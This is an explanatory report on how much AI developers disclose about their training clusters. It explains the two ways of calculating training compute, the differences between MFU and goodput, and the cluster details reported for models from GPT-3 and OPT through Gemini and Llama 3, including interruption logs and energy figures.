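# What frontier model technical reports disclose about their training clusters

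## Cluster figures and how training compute is calculated from them

Developers train large AI models on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A training run often uses thousands of accelerators for weeks. Together with the network that connects them, they make up the training cluster. During the run, the model processes text and other data split into small units called tokens, and training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The total arithmetic in the run is its training compute. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP) and the speed of a chip or cluster in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

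Outsiders care about training compute because it is a rough measure of a model's scale and because some laws impose duties based on it, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the European Union. A developer may state the figure. If not, readers can often calculate it from details of the cluster or the model, if the developer has published enough of them. Disclosure varies considerably. Meta described the cluster behind Llama 3 at length in 2024, while OpenAI gave no hardware details for GPT-4 in 2023.

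Details of a training cluster fit most naturally in a technical report, a developer's paper on how it built a model and how the model performs. A model card is a short standard summary of a model's properties, uses and limits, and has room for perhaps a line or two on hardware. System cards accompany a release and deal mainly with safety tests and risks, so even a very long one may not mention the cluster. The EU's AI Act requires separate "technical documentation", which covers computing resources and energy use, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers must give it to regulators on request but need not publish it.

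### What a full disclosure contains

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores AI companies on how much they disclose, and nine of its 100 questions concern compute. These cover the compute used for the final run, the compute including research and development, the run's duration, the type and amount of hardware, the compute provider, energy use, carbon emissions, water use, and how compute is divided among the company's teams. A separate question covers the model's cost. Anyone recalculating the training compute also needs the number format, the utilization and a record of interruptions, and would find details of the network useful.

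Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives nearly the full set of figures. Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. The table gives the figures for its pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a large, general dataset. A dash marks an item missing from the report's description of the GPU fleet.

| Item | Use to a reader | Beam pretraining |
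|---|---|---|
| Accelerator type | Look up peak speed, memory and power draw | Nvidia GB300 |
| Number of accelerators | With the type, find the cluster's top speed | 6,144 |
| Number format | Choose the right peak speed | Mainly BF16 |
| Interconnect | Judge whether the utilization is plausible | 1.8 terabytes/s per GPU within a rack; 400 gigabits/s per GPU between racks |
| Utilization | Turn top speed into actual speed | 21% in steady running, 18% on average |
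| Duration or GPU-hours | Turn speed into a total | 21.9 days, or about 3.2 million GPU-hours |
| Interruptions | Subtract lost time | 103 recoveries; 77.0% of elapsed time productive |
| Location | Identify the power grid and the jurisdiction | – |
| Energy | Check the chip count; estimate emissions | – |
| Cost | Check the GPU-hours against rental prices | – |

Chip counts need some care because a developer could honestly report the total with or without spares. Reflection AI ran its job on 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the other eight as spares for lower-priority work. At that rate, 6,144 working GPUs occupy 96 racks, which hold 6,912 GPUs in total.

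Compute formulas don't include the interconnect, but it limits how much of a cluster's speed a developer can use. In the most common arrangement, each GPU processes its own share of the data, and the GPUs must pool their results before updating the model's parameters, so slow links leave GPUs idle. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes this and three other ways of dividing the work, each with its own pattern of traffic. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) allows for slower links when estimating costs on Nvidia's H800, a chip with the same peak speed as the better-known H100 but worse memory and interconnect bandwidth. It assumes that pretraining uses 15–35% of the peak. The usual range for large runs is 30–50%, according to *Estimation*, the guide to Epoch AI's database of models.

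### Two routes to training compute

One route starts from the model and ignores the hardware:

**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

The 6 comes from counting operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that this takes two calculations per layer, one for how the error depends on the layer's parameters and one for how it depends on the layer's input. The preceding layer needs the second result for its own calculations. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP, for a total of 6.

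The distinction between active and total parameters matters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters in total but uses only 23.4 billion for any one token. Putting the total into the formula would overstate the compute by a factor of about 21.

The formula leaves out the compute that the attention mechanism uses to compare each token with others in the same passage. That compute depends on the length of the passage, so it can't be calculated from the parameter count alone. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) follows Google's PaLM paper in adding 12 × layers × attention heads × head size × sequence length for every token. This term is often small. Reflection AI puts it at about 2% of the total compute in Beam's pretraining.

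The other route starts from the machines:

**training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × MFU**

MFU, or model FLOP utilization, is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into operations the model mathematically requires. The European Commission (2025) gives formulas for calculating compute from hardware use and from operation counts in the annex to its guidelines for general-purpose AI models, and lets developers use any method they judge accurate to within 30%. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the data, because developers often don't report utilization, which then has to be guessed for the hardware calculation.

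Suppose a developer reports 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each, running for 60 days at 40% MFU. Sixty days is 5.184 million seconds, so the total is 10,000 × 5.184 million × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about twice the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but at 19% MFU the same run would fall just below it.

If the report also gives 200 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens, the first formula yields 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP. This is within 2% of the hardware figure, so a reader can be fairly confident that both sets of numbers describe the same run. With 10 trillion tokens, the formula would yield only 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The gap might mean that the true MFU was nearer 23%, or that the cluster did only about 35 days' worth of useful work on this model. If the developer had withheld the token count, a reader could calculate it from the hardware figure as about 17.3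 trillion, but would have nothing left to check it against.

Cost and energy are weaker checks. The invented run takes 14.4 million GPU-hours, which would cost between about $22 million and $43 million at the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. A stated cost well outside that range probably covers something else, such as staff or failed runs, or uses a different way of pricing the hardware. Epoch AI estimates power by multiplying the number of chips by the rated power of each, then by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 (its 2025 figure) for cooling and other building overheads. With H100s, which are rated at 700 watts, the cluster would draw nearly 14 megawatts at full load and use about 20 gigawatt-hours in 60 days.

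### MFU, hardware utilization and goodput

Developers publish several similar-looking percentages, but only MFU belongs in the hardware formula. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) follows the PaLM paper in distinguishing MFU from hardware FLOP utilization. MFU counts the operations required for one forward and one backward pass, regardless of implementation, while hardware FLOP utilization counts every operation the chips perform.

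MFU and hardware utilization differ when a developer recomputes intermediate results. The backward pass needs these results from the forward pass, but storing them all can exceed a chip's memory. Developers often discard most of them and calculate them again when needed. In the extreme case this means a second forward pass, which raises the arithmetic from 6 FLOP per parameter per token to 8. Korthikanti and colleagues at Nvidia found that full recomputation added 30–40% to execution time. They then recomputed only the parts that take up much memory and little arithmetic, and split more of the storage across chips. For a model of 530 billion parameters on 2,240 A100 GPUs, MFU rose from 42.1% to 54.2%. Hardware utilization would have changed little, because the slower version performed about a third more operations than the model required, which already put its hardware utilization at around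 56%. Using hardware utilization in the formula when a developer recomputes will therefore overstate training compute by up to a third.

Reflection AI defines goodput as the time spent on training steps that survive into the final model, divided by the total elapsed time. When a chip fails, the run stops, goes back to its last saved state and repeats the steps since then. Beam's pretraining recovered from 103 such stops, about five a day, with a median of 9.7 minutes before the first new step. Goodput for the whole run was 77.0%. Part of the shortfall came from 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for other purposes.

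Beam's training compute, for example, is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when calculated from parameters and tokens, but 4.7 × 10^24, about 40% more, when calculated from chips, days and average MFU. Multiplying the second figure by goodput lowers it to 3.6 × 10^24, within 9% of the first, and rounding in the published MFU could explain some of the remaining gap. After each restart, the cluster took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal efficiency, and Reflection AI counts this slow recovery in MFU, not goodput. The average MFU of 18% is therefore the right one to use here. Using the steady-state MFU of 21% would give 4.2 × 10^24, which is too high.

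Other companies define goodput differently. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), a paper on Google's TPU systems, divides it into a scheduling part (how often all of a job's chips are available at once), a runtime part (losses such as slow data loading) and a program part (how well the code uses the chips). The program part overlaps with MFU, so multiplying this broader goodput by MFU would count the same loss twice.

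### Which peak the percentage refers to

An accelerator's peak speed depends on the number format, because it computes faster on numbers stored in fewer bits. BF16 uses 16 bits per number and FP8 uses 8. For the H800, Denain and Wu use a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in BF16 and 1.513 × 10^15 in FP8. An H800 that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s on a model therefore has an MFU of 40% against the BF16 peak and 26% against the FP8 peak.

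Researchers have not settled on which peak to divide by when calculating utilization. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) uses the peak for whatever precision the run uses. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure, always uses the BF16 peak, as does Reflection AI for Beam, at 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s per GPU. Either choice gives the right compute if the percentage is multiplied by the same peak used to calculate it. Multiplying the 40% by the FP8 peak gives 1.5 times the correct figure. Operations count equally at any precision under both the European Commission's rules and Epoch AI's.

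MFU figures can also differ in what they leave out of the numerator. Beam's MFU fell to 13.7% in midtraining, a later stage with passages of up to 32,000 tokens, and to 7.7% with passages of up to 512,000. Reflection AI's count omits the attention comparisons, which grow with passage length, so some of that drop probably reflects the omission rather than idle chips. The company warns against reading differences in MFU as differences in efficiency without first aligning how the figures are calculated.

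### The final run and everything before it

Both formulas calculate the compute for one run. Before the final training run, which produces the released model, a developer also pays for small-scale experiments, synthetic data, failed attempts and models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, about $500 million out of $5 billion. For two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026, the shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, over periods of about a year. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

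The boundaries of the final run are also unclear. It includes the stages after pretraining, which are no longer small. Beam's main campaign of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results, used about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks. That is roughly 7 million GPU-hours, more than twice the pretraining total. Roughly four-fifths of those GPUs generated the model's attempts, which requires only forward passes, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Applying the factor of 6 to the pretraining tokens leaves out all of the compute used after pretraining.

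The European Commission's legal threshold counts more compute than the final training run uses, but less than total development. Developers must include the compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, even for samples they discard, so if they generate 100 samples and train on the best 10, all 100 count. They may exclude exploratory research, discarded experiments, evaluations and recomputation. A figure for "training compute" may therefore cover pretraining alone, every stage of the final run, or the Commission's wider total, and two developers can report different figures for much the same work.

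## What developers reported from 2020 to early 2024

From 2020 to early 2023, developers of the best-known language models generally published parameter and token counts, so readers could calculate training compute even when papers gave few details about the hardware. OpenAI stopped publishing these figures with GPT-4 in March 2023. At the end of that year, Google described the machines used to train Gemini in some detail but left out how many it used and for how long.

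### GPT-3 and PaLM

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, states the model's training compute but covers the cluster in a couple of sentences. OpenAI used Nvidia V100 GPUs on part of a high-bandwidth cluster that Microsoft provided. To limit the data passing between machines, it placed different layers on different GPUs and also split the matrix multiplications within layers. The paper does not disclose the number of GPUs, the training time or the utilization.

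An appendix sets out the compute calculation. GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. Brown and colleagues also expressed this as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 FLOP/s sustained for a day. The same total could come from 1,000 GPUs sustaining 36.4 trillion FLOP/s each for 100 days, or from 10,000 GPUs doing so for ten days. Without a chip count or a duration, readers could not tell which was closer or check the total against the hardware.

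The calculation leaves out attention, which Brown and colleagues say typically accounts for less than 10% of the total compute for the models they examined. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with 96 attention heads of size 128, and processes passages of 2,048 tokens. With those dimensions, the PaLM paper's formula for attention would add 2.8% to the compute per token. That is an upper limit, because GPT-3's layers alternate between full attention and a sparse version that compares fewer tokens.

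The appendix also covers several models from other companies and seven smaller versions of GPT-3, which together took 14% as much compute as the largest. For Google's T5, Brown and colleagues halved the factor to 3, because each token passes through only half of that model's parameters. Outsiders later had to make similar estimates for OpenAI's own models. The team estimated that generating 100 pages of text with GPT-3 could take about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, but gave no energy figure for training.

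Google disclosed more about its hardware in April 2022. Its paper on PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, introduced MFU and reported the number of TPUs, their arrangement in pods (large groups of directly connected chips) and the utilization they reached. Readers could therefore use the developer's own utilization figure in the hardware formula instead of guessing one.

### OPT-175B and its logbook

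A month later, Meta AI published the most candid account of a large training run up to that time. The company built OPT-175B to roughly match GPT-3 and to be shared with other researchers. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) reported training the model on 992 Nvidia A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, at up to 147 trillion FLOP/s per GPU.

They also reported that, over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 hosts, the servers that hold the GPUs. At each manual restart, the team paused the run, used diagnostic tests to find faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last saved state. Since they replaced far more hosts than they made manual restarts, they estimated that the run had also restarted automatically more than 70 times. Sometimes training became unstable and the model's error rose sharply. The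 team then discarded the recent work, went back to an earlier saved state and continued with smaller adjustments to the parameters.

Meta released the code and the team's logbook, a day-to-day account of the process. Zhang and colleagues wrote that earlier publications had generally omitted such details. They wanted to show how much human work, as well as compute, a run needs when the infrastructure is unstable. They also wanted to show how a theoretical carbon estimate, which assumes that nothing fails, differs from an estimate for the whole development process. They estimated 75 tons of CO2-equivalent for the model, or about twice that with preliminary experiments, comparison models and downtime.

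In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) compared the energy use of their own models with that of OPT-175B. Citing the OPT-175B logbook, they assumed 34 days of training on 992 GPUs, or 809,472 GPU-hours.

Training OPT's 175 billion parameters on the scheduled 300 billion tokens would take about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. At Meta's reported maximum of 147 trillion FLOP/s on each of 992 GPUs, the run would last 25 days, nine fewer than the logs suggest. Time lost to failures could explain the gap, as could an average speed well below the maximum. The 147 trillion may also include recomputed operations. If it includes full recomputation, the useful speed would be about 110 trillion FLOP/s and the run would last 33 days.

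The difference affects utilization estimates. The A100's peak for 16-bit arithmetic is 312 trillion FLOP/s, so the published speed is 47% of peak, but MFU would be only 35% if the figure includes full recomputation. Zhang and colleagues did not define their figure precisely enough to settle this. Utilization, the central number in the hardware formula, therefore remains uncertain by a third, even though they published a chip count, a speed and a logbook.

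### BLOOM, LLaMA and energy accounting

Energy and carbon figures also gave indirect information about the hardware. BigScience, an international research collaboration, trained its 176-billion-parameter model on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. *BLOOM* (2022) reported that training used 433 megawatt-hours of electricity, which caused 25 tons of emissions. Including other sources, such as equipment manufacturing, brought the total to about 81 tons.

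BigScience probably calculated its energy figure for BLOOM, 433 MWh, from GPU-hours and did not read it off a meter. Touvron and colleagues list 1,082,880 GPU-hours for BLOOM on A100s with a rated power of 400 watts, and multiplying the two gives 433 MWh. A reader can therefore recover the GPU-hours from the energy figure, but can't use it as an independent check on them.

Carbon figures are even harder to convert into compute, because they depend on the power grid. BLOOM's emissions were low largely because French electricity produces only about 0.057 kg of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour. Touvron and colleagues recalculated the emissions of several models as if they had all trained in the same data center on average US electricity, at 0.385 kg per kilowatt-hour. By their method, BLOOM's total rose from 27 tons to 183, and OPT's from 82 to 137. BLOOM took about a third more GPU-hours than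 OPT, although its published emissions were only a third as high, at 25 tons compared with 75.

*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) continues this kind of accounting for a much smaller open model, trained on newer GPUs at Jean Zay. It takes the yearly footprint of that part of the supercomputer, including the manufacture of its chips, storage and cooling equipment, and assigns Lucie 7B a share based on its 574,564 GPU-hours. That share is 21.1 tons of CO2-equivalent and about 76 cubic meters of water used on site.

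Meta's first LLaMA paper, from February 2023, gives enough figures for several cross-checks, though it has no logbook. Meta trained the largest version, with 65.2 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used 2,048 A100s, each processing around 380 tokens per second, and the paper reports a duration of approximately 21 days. The parameter and token counts imply a training compute of 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1.7 times GPT-3's. The processing speed implies 149 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, or an MFU of about 48%. This MFU is calculated from tokens per second, so it excludes recomputed operations and avoids the ambiguity in OPT's figure.

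The paper reports 1,022,362 GPU-hours for this model. Spread over 2,048 GPUs, that is 20.8 days, exactly the time 1.4 trillion tokens would take at the stated speed. Touvron and colleagues therefore seem to have calculated the GPU-hours from the speed, with no allowance for failures or restarts, so the figure doesn't provide a further check. They published no record of interruptions, so the real run may have occupied the cluster for longer.

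Their energy estimate of 449 MWh for the largest model is also probably too low. It multiplies GPU-hours by the GPU's rated power and adds 10% for cooling and other building overheads, but omits the power used by the rest of the server. Epoch AI's multiplier of 1.82 for that equipment would raise the estimate to about 820 MWh.

Figures from these three projects also indicate how much of development the final runs accounted for. Meta's estimate for OPT implies that the final run caused about half of the project's emissions. BigScience put the share at 37% for BLOOM, with the rest coming from sources that included intermediate training runs and evaluation. Touvron and colleagues estimated that developing LLaMA took 2,638 MWh, of which the final runs of all four model sizes used 777 MWh, or 29%. The total is rough, since they described it as about five months on 2,048 GPUs, but under their own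 assumptions 2,638 MWh would last only 122 days, or four months. All three shares are well above the 9.6% of research and development compute spending that Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI's final runs in 2024, though emissions, electricity and spending are different measures.

### GPT-4

OpenAI published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) the month after the LLaMA paper. The company disclosed that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard design for language models, that its training data included public and licensed material, and that the model was then refined using human feedback. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI withheld all further details of the "architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method, or similar". Because it did not disclose the number of parameters, tokens or chips, or the training duration, neither formula for training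 compute can be used, and outsiders have had to estimate the total less directly.

OpenAI did publish how compute related to performance. It had built its training software to behave predictably at different scales, because a run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to tune by trial and error. To test this, the company trained a series of smaller models in the same way and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text, on internal code that was not in the training data. It then fitted a curve to the results:

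**L(C) = aC^b + c**

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are constants that OpenAI estimated from the smaller models. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used. Each smaller model used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the main run began, without using partial results, and the prediction closely matched the actual loss.

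OpenAI made a similar prediction of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one it plotted, and almost as accurate for most of the others. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

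None of this reveals how much compute GPT-4 used. OpenAI's charts set GPT-4's compute to 1 and show the other models as fractions of it. This change of units alters the constant a but not the predicted loss, so the company could demonstrate the method without giving an absolute number. If it had stated the compute of even one smaller model, readers could have worked out GPT-4's from the chart.

The few clues about infrastructure are in the credits. OpenAI thanked Microsoft Azure, its cloud provider, for supporting the training with "infrastructure design and management". It also named leads for supercomputing, throughput, hardware correctness and uptime. Ten people were credited with scaling the compute cluster for pretraining, and a larger group with "training run babysitting". OpenAI evidently faced the same kinds of problems that Meta had described for OPT, but it published no failure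 counts or other measurements of them.

### Gemini 1.0

In December 2023, Google's Gemini Team described its training infrastructure in a section of *Gemini* (2023). Google trained the Gemini models on two generations of its own chips, TPUv4 and TPUv5e, depending on the model's size and configuration. For Ultra, the largest model, it used "a large fleet" of TPUv4 chips in more than one data center. Google called this a significant increase in scale over PaLM 2, its previous flagship, but didn't say how large the increase was.

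Google reported that it deploys TPUv4 chips in SuperPods of 4,096, each with an optical switch that can rearrange the links between blocks of 64 chips in about ten seconds. For Gemini Ultra, it kept a few blocks in each SuperPod in reserve to replace failed hardware and allow maintenance without stopping the run. Within a SuperPod, Google split the model across the chips, which exchange data over fast direct links. Across SuperPods, it split the training data, so it used the slower network between buildings and sites mainly to combine results from different copies of the model. The run was synchronous, meaning all the SuperPods completed each training step together.

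At this scale, reloading a saved model from storage after each failure, as Meta did with OPT, would have wasted too much time. Google instead kept redundant copies of the model's state in the chips' memory, so that it could restore the run from an intact copy after a failure. Google reported that recovery was much faster than for PaLM and PaLM 2, and that goodput on its largest training job rose from 85% to 97%, which cut lost time from 15% of the total to 3%. It defined goodput much as Reflection AI later did for Beam.

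Some faults don't stop a run. In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error, and the mistake can spread through the model's parameters. Google expected such events to affect training every week or two. Its engineers had made the computation deterministic, so getting a different result when they repeated a step on healthy hardware would point to a faulty chip. They also ran checks on idle machines.

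Google's report explains a good deal about how to run a very large cluster, but not how much computing went into the model. It omits the number of SuperPods, the length of the run, and the MFU. Google combined SuperPods from multiple data centers, so it must have used at least two, or roughly 8,000 chips, but the report doesn't establish a maximum.

The other formula can't be used either, because Google disclosed parameter counts only for the two smallest models (1.8 billion and 3.25 billion). Google did say that it chose the number of training tokens for its largest models using the approach of the 2022 Chinchilla study, which recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. If Google kept to that ratio, training compute would be about 120 times the square of the parameter count. A model with 200 billion parameters would then need 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP and one with 500 billion would need 3 × 10^25 FLOP,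 so the range of possible values is very wide without the parameter count.

The table compares five company reports. A dash marks an item the developer did not disclose. The compute figures for OPT and LLaMA are calculated from parameter and token counts.

| Item | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) | LLaMA 65B (February 2023) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Gemini Ultra (December 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
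| Accelerator | V100 | A100, 80 GB | A100, 80 GB | – | TPUv4 |
| Number of accelerators | – | 992 | 2,048 | – | – |
| Provider or owner of the cluster | Microsoft | – | – | Microsoft Azure | Google |
| Duration | – | About 2 months | About 21 days | – | – |
| Speed per accelerator | – | Up to 147 trillion FLOP/s | About 380 tokens/s | – | – |
| Interruptions | – | At least 35 manual restarts; an estimated 70 or more automatic | – | – | 97% goodput |
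| Parameters | 174.6 billion | 175 billion | 65.2 billion | – | – |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 300 billion (schedule) | 1.4 trillion | – | – |
| Training compute | 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP | – | – |
| Training energy | – | – | 449 MWh | – | – |
| Carbon emissions | – | 75 tons | 173 tons (at the US grid average) | – | – |

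## The Llama 3 paper of July 2024

Meta published *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* on July 23, 2024, together with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters. The paper describes the training cluster from the servers up to the top of the network, gives utilization for three configurations, and lists the causes of 419 unexpected interruptions. Meta reported the total GPU-hours in a separate model card. A reader with both documents can calculate training compute by either formula and compare the results.

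### Servers, storage and network

Meta trained the 405B model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. Each server holds eight GPUs and two CPUs, and Nvidia's NVLink connects the GPUs inside it. The run used two-thirds of a cluster of 24,576 GPUs. Meta (2024) had announced two clusters of about this size that March and planned to own 350,000 H100s by the end of the year. Its largest run used less than 5% of that planned total.

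The storage system holds 240 petabytes on 7,500 servers. It can sustain 2 terabytes per second and reach 7 in bursts. The hardest part is storing checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's state. All the GPUs write at once, each saving between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes. GPUs pause while they save, but saving less often means that a failure destroys more work.

The network runs on Ethernet, with a protocol called RoCE that lets one machine read and write another's memory directly. It has three layers:

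- **Rack:** one switch connects 16 GPUs in two servers.
- **Pod:** a second layer of switches connects 192 racks, or 3,072 GPUs, with enough capacity for all of them to communicate at full speed.
- **Cluster:** a third layer connects eight pods in the same data center building.

Only the third layer is oversubscribed, at a ratio of 1:7, meaning that the GPUs in a pod can together send seven times as much traffic as the links out of the pod can carry. Each GPU has a 400-gigabit-per-second connection, but if all of them sent data to other pods at once, each would get about 57 gigabits per second. A job with 16,384 GPUs needs at least six pods, so Meta had to use these links, and it arranged the work to send little data over them.

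Training also produces a few very large streams of data, which can end up on the same link while other links sit idle. Meta split the traffic between each pair of GPUs into 16 streams and changed the routing to spread them evenly. It trained the smaller Llama 3 models on a cluster with InfiniBand, a specialized alternative to Ethernet, and tuned the InfiniBand and Ethernet networks to perform equally well.

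### How Meta split the model

No single GPU could hold the model, so Meta divided the work among GPUs in up to four ways at once. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations within a layer, and context parallelism splits a long passage of text into segments. Pipeline parallelism gives different GPUs different layers, and data parallelism gives different groups of GPUs different passages. For most of the training at full scale, Meta used 8-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and 128-way data parallelism, for a total of 16,384 GPUs. It added context parallelism only for long passages.

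Meta ordered the splits to suit the speed of the network links. GPUs sharing a layer exchange data several times per layer and have to wait for it, so Meta kept each group of eight inside one server. Data-parallel groups exchange results only once per training step and can do much of this while calculating, so they can work over the slower links between pods.

*Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from Meta, explains how the hardware also influenced the model's design. The first and last pipeline stages have extra work because they convert text into the model's internal form and back. Meta removed one layer from each, so the model has 126 layers instead of 128. In a smaller test model, the change raised speed by 6.5%. It also freed enough memory for Meta to stop recomputing intermediate results, so the published speeds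 for ordinary passages don't have the ambiguity of OPT-175B's.

### Utilization

Meta reported an MFU of 38–43% against the H100's BF16 peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s.

| GPUs | Passage length (tokens) | Split (tensor × context × pipeline × data) | Passages per data-parallel group | Speed per GPU (trillion FLOP/s) | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 8 × 1 × 16 × 64 | 32 | 430 | 43% |
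| 16,384 | 8,192 | 8 × 1 × 16 × 128 | 16 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 8 × 16 × 16 × 8 | 16 | 380 | 38% |

Doubling the number of GPUs raised the cluster's total speed by a factor of 1.86. Meta kept each training step at 16 million tokens, so with twice as many groups of GPUs, each group received half as many passages. Each group processes its passages in a pipeline, where later stages wait at the start of a step and earlier stages wait at the end. With fewer passages to process in between, the GPUs spent a larger share of each step waiting.

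Chu and colleagues put this idle time at 5% of computing time when a group has twice as many passages as pipeline stages, and at 12% when the numbers are equal. The first two rows of the table match these conditions, with 32 and then 16 passages for 16 stages. The extra idle time alone would lower the speed from 430 trillion FLOP/s to about 403 trillion, which is nearly all of the drop to 400 trillion.

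The further drop on long passages came from uneven work across GPUs. Meta prevented tokens from attending to other documents in the same passage, so a GPU whose text came from one long document had more work than one with many short documents. In Chu and colleagues' tests on about 8,000 GPUs, the slowest GPU spent 1.44 times as long computing as the fastest. Communication for context parallelism took 7.64% of the elapsed time, and about two-thirds of that was spent waiting for the slowest GPU in a group.

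Other large H100 runs reached similar utilization. Narayanan reports about 405 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, or 41% of peak, for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B on 6,144 H100s. But Meta's table doesn't cover the whole run. All three rows use 16 million tokens per step, a size Meta adopted only after 2.87 trillion tokens, so the utilization for about the first 18% of training is unknown.

### The interruption log

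During a 54-day period of pretraining, Meta recorded 466 interruptions. Of these, 47 were planned, for firmware upgrades or changes to the configuration or data. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours. This table groups Meta's 18 categories of unexpected interruption, with shares calculated from the counts.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
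| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 17.2% |
| Other GPU problems, including silent data corruption | 48 | 11.5% |
| Software bugs and dependencies | 56 | 13.4% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 7.6% |
| Other server parts | 21 | 5.0% |
| Communication timeouts of unknown cause | 7 | 1.7% |

The paper gives the share of unexpected interruptions caused by faulty GPUs as 30.1%, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The percentage is more likely to be wrong than the count, because the counts for all causes add up to exactly 419. Meta's statement that GPU problems caused 58.7% of unexpected interruptions has the same error because it adds up the printed percentages, whereas the counts give 64%.

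Despite the failures, Meta reported an effective training time, its term for goodput, of more than 90%. The 466 interruptions therefore took up less than 10% of the 54 days, or less than about 17 minutes each on average. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* estimates that saving checkpoints and repeating lost work would take about 2.1% of the time if Meta saved every four minutes. It also estimates that reloading the model after a failure takes roughly five minutes, which would add about 3% at Meta's rate of interruptions. The total of about 5% is consistent with Meta's figure.

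Automation handled almost all recoveries, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Two years earlier, Meta's OPT-175B team had restarted its much smaller run by hand at least 35 times. Based on Touvron and colleagues' estimate of its length, the OPT run had a manual or automatic restart about every 7,700 GPU-hours, compared with about every 50,000 GPU-hours for Llama 3.

The log also covers problems that slow a run without stopping it. Training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because the GPUs ran slower in the midday heat. One slow GPU could hold up thousands of others, and Meta built tools to find the slow ones. When all the GPUs paused or restarted together, the data center's power draw could jump by tens of megawatts. The run's GPUs are rated at a combined 11.5 megawatts, excluding the rest of the servers and the cooling.

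Few companies publish comparable failure data. Epoch AI notes that GPUs fail too rarely for small clusters to give good measurements, and that manufacturers rarely disclose failure data. New hardware also fails more often at first, so early figures can mislead. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the infrastructure company Lablup, describes public evidence from production clusters as limited. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs, or one every 39,000 GPU-hours. That is close to Meta's rate, although the sample is small and the definitions differ.

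### How later work uses the log

Epoch AI divides the GPU-hours in the 54 days by the 419 interruptions and concludes that an H100 fails about once every 50,000 hours. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 30 minutes. The rate is reasonable for job interruptions but overstates how often GPUs break, because the 419 include software bugs, network faults and server maintenance. Counting only the 268 GPU problems gives one per 79,000 hours, or about nine years of continuous use.

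*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites Meta for a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours. That interval is 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, including planned maintenance. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, which works out to roughly one every four hours.

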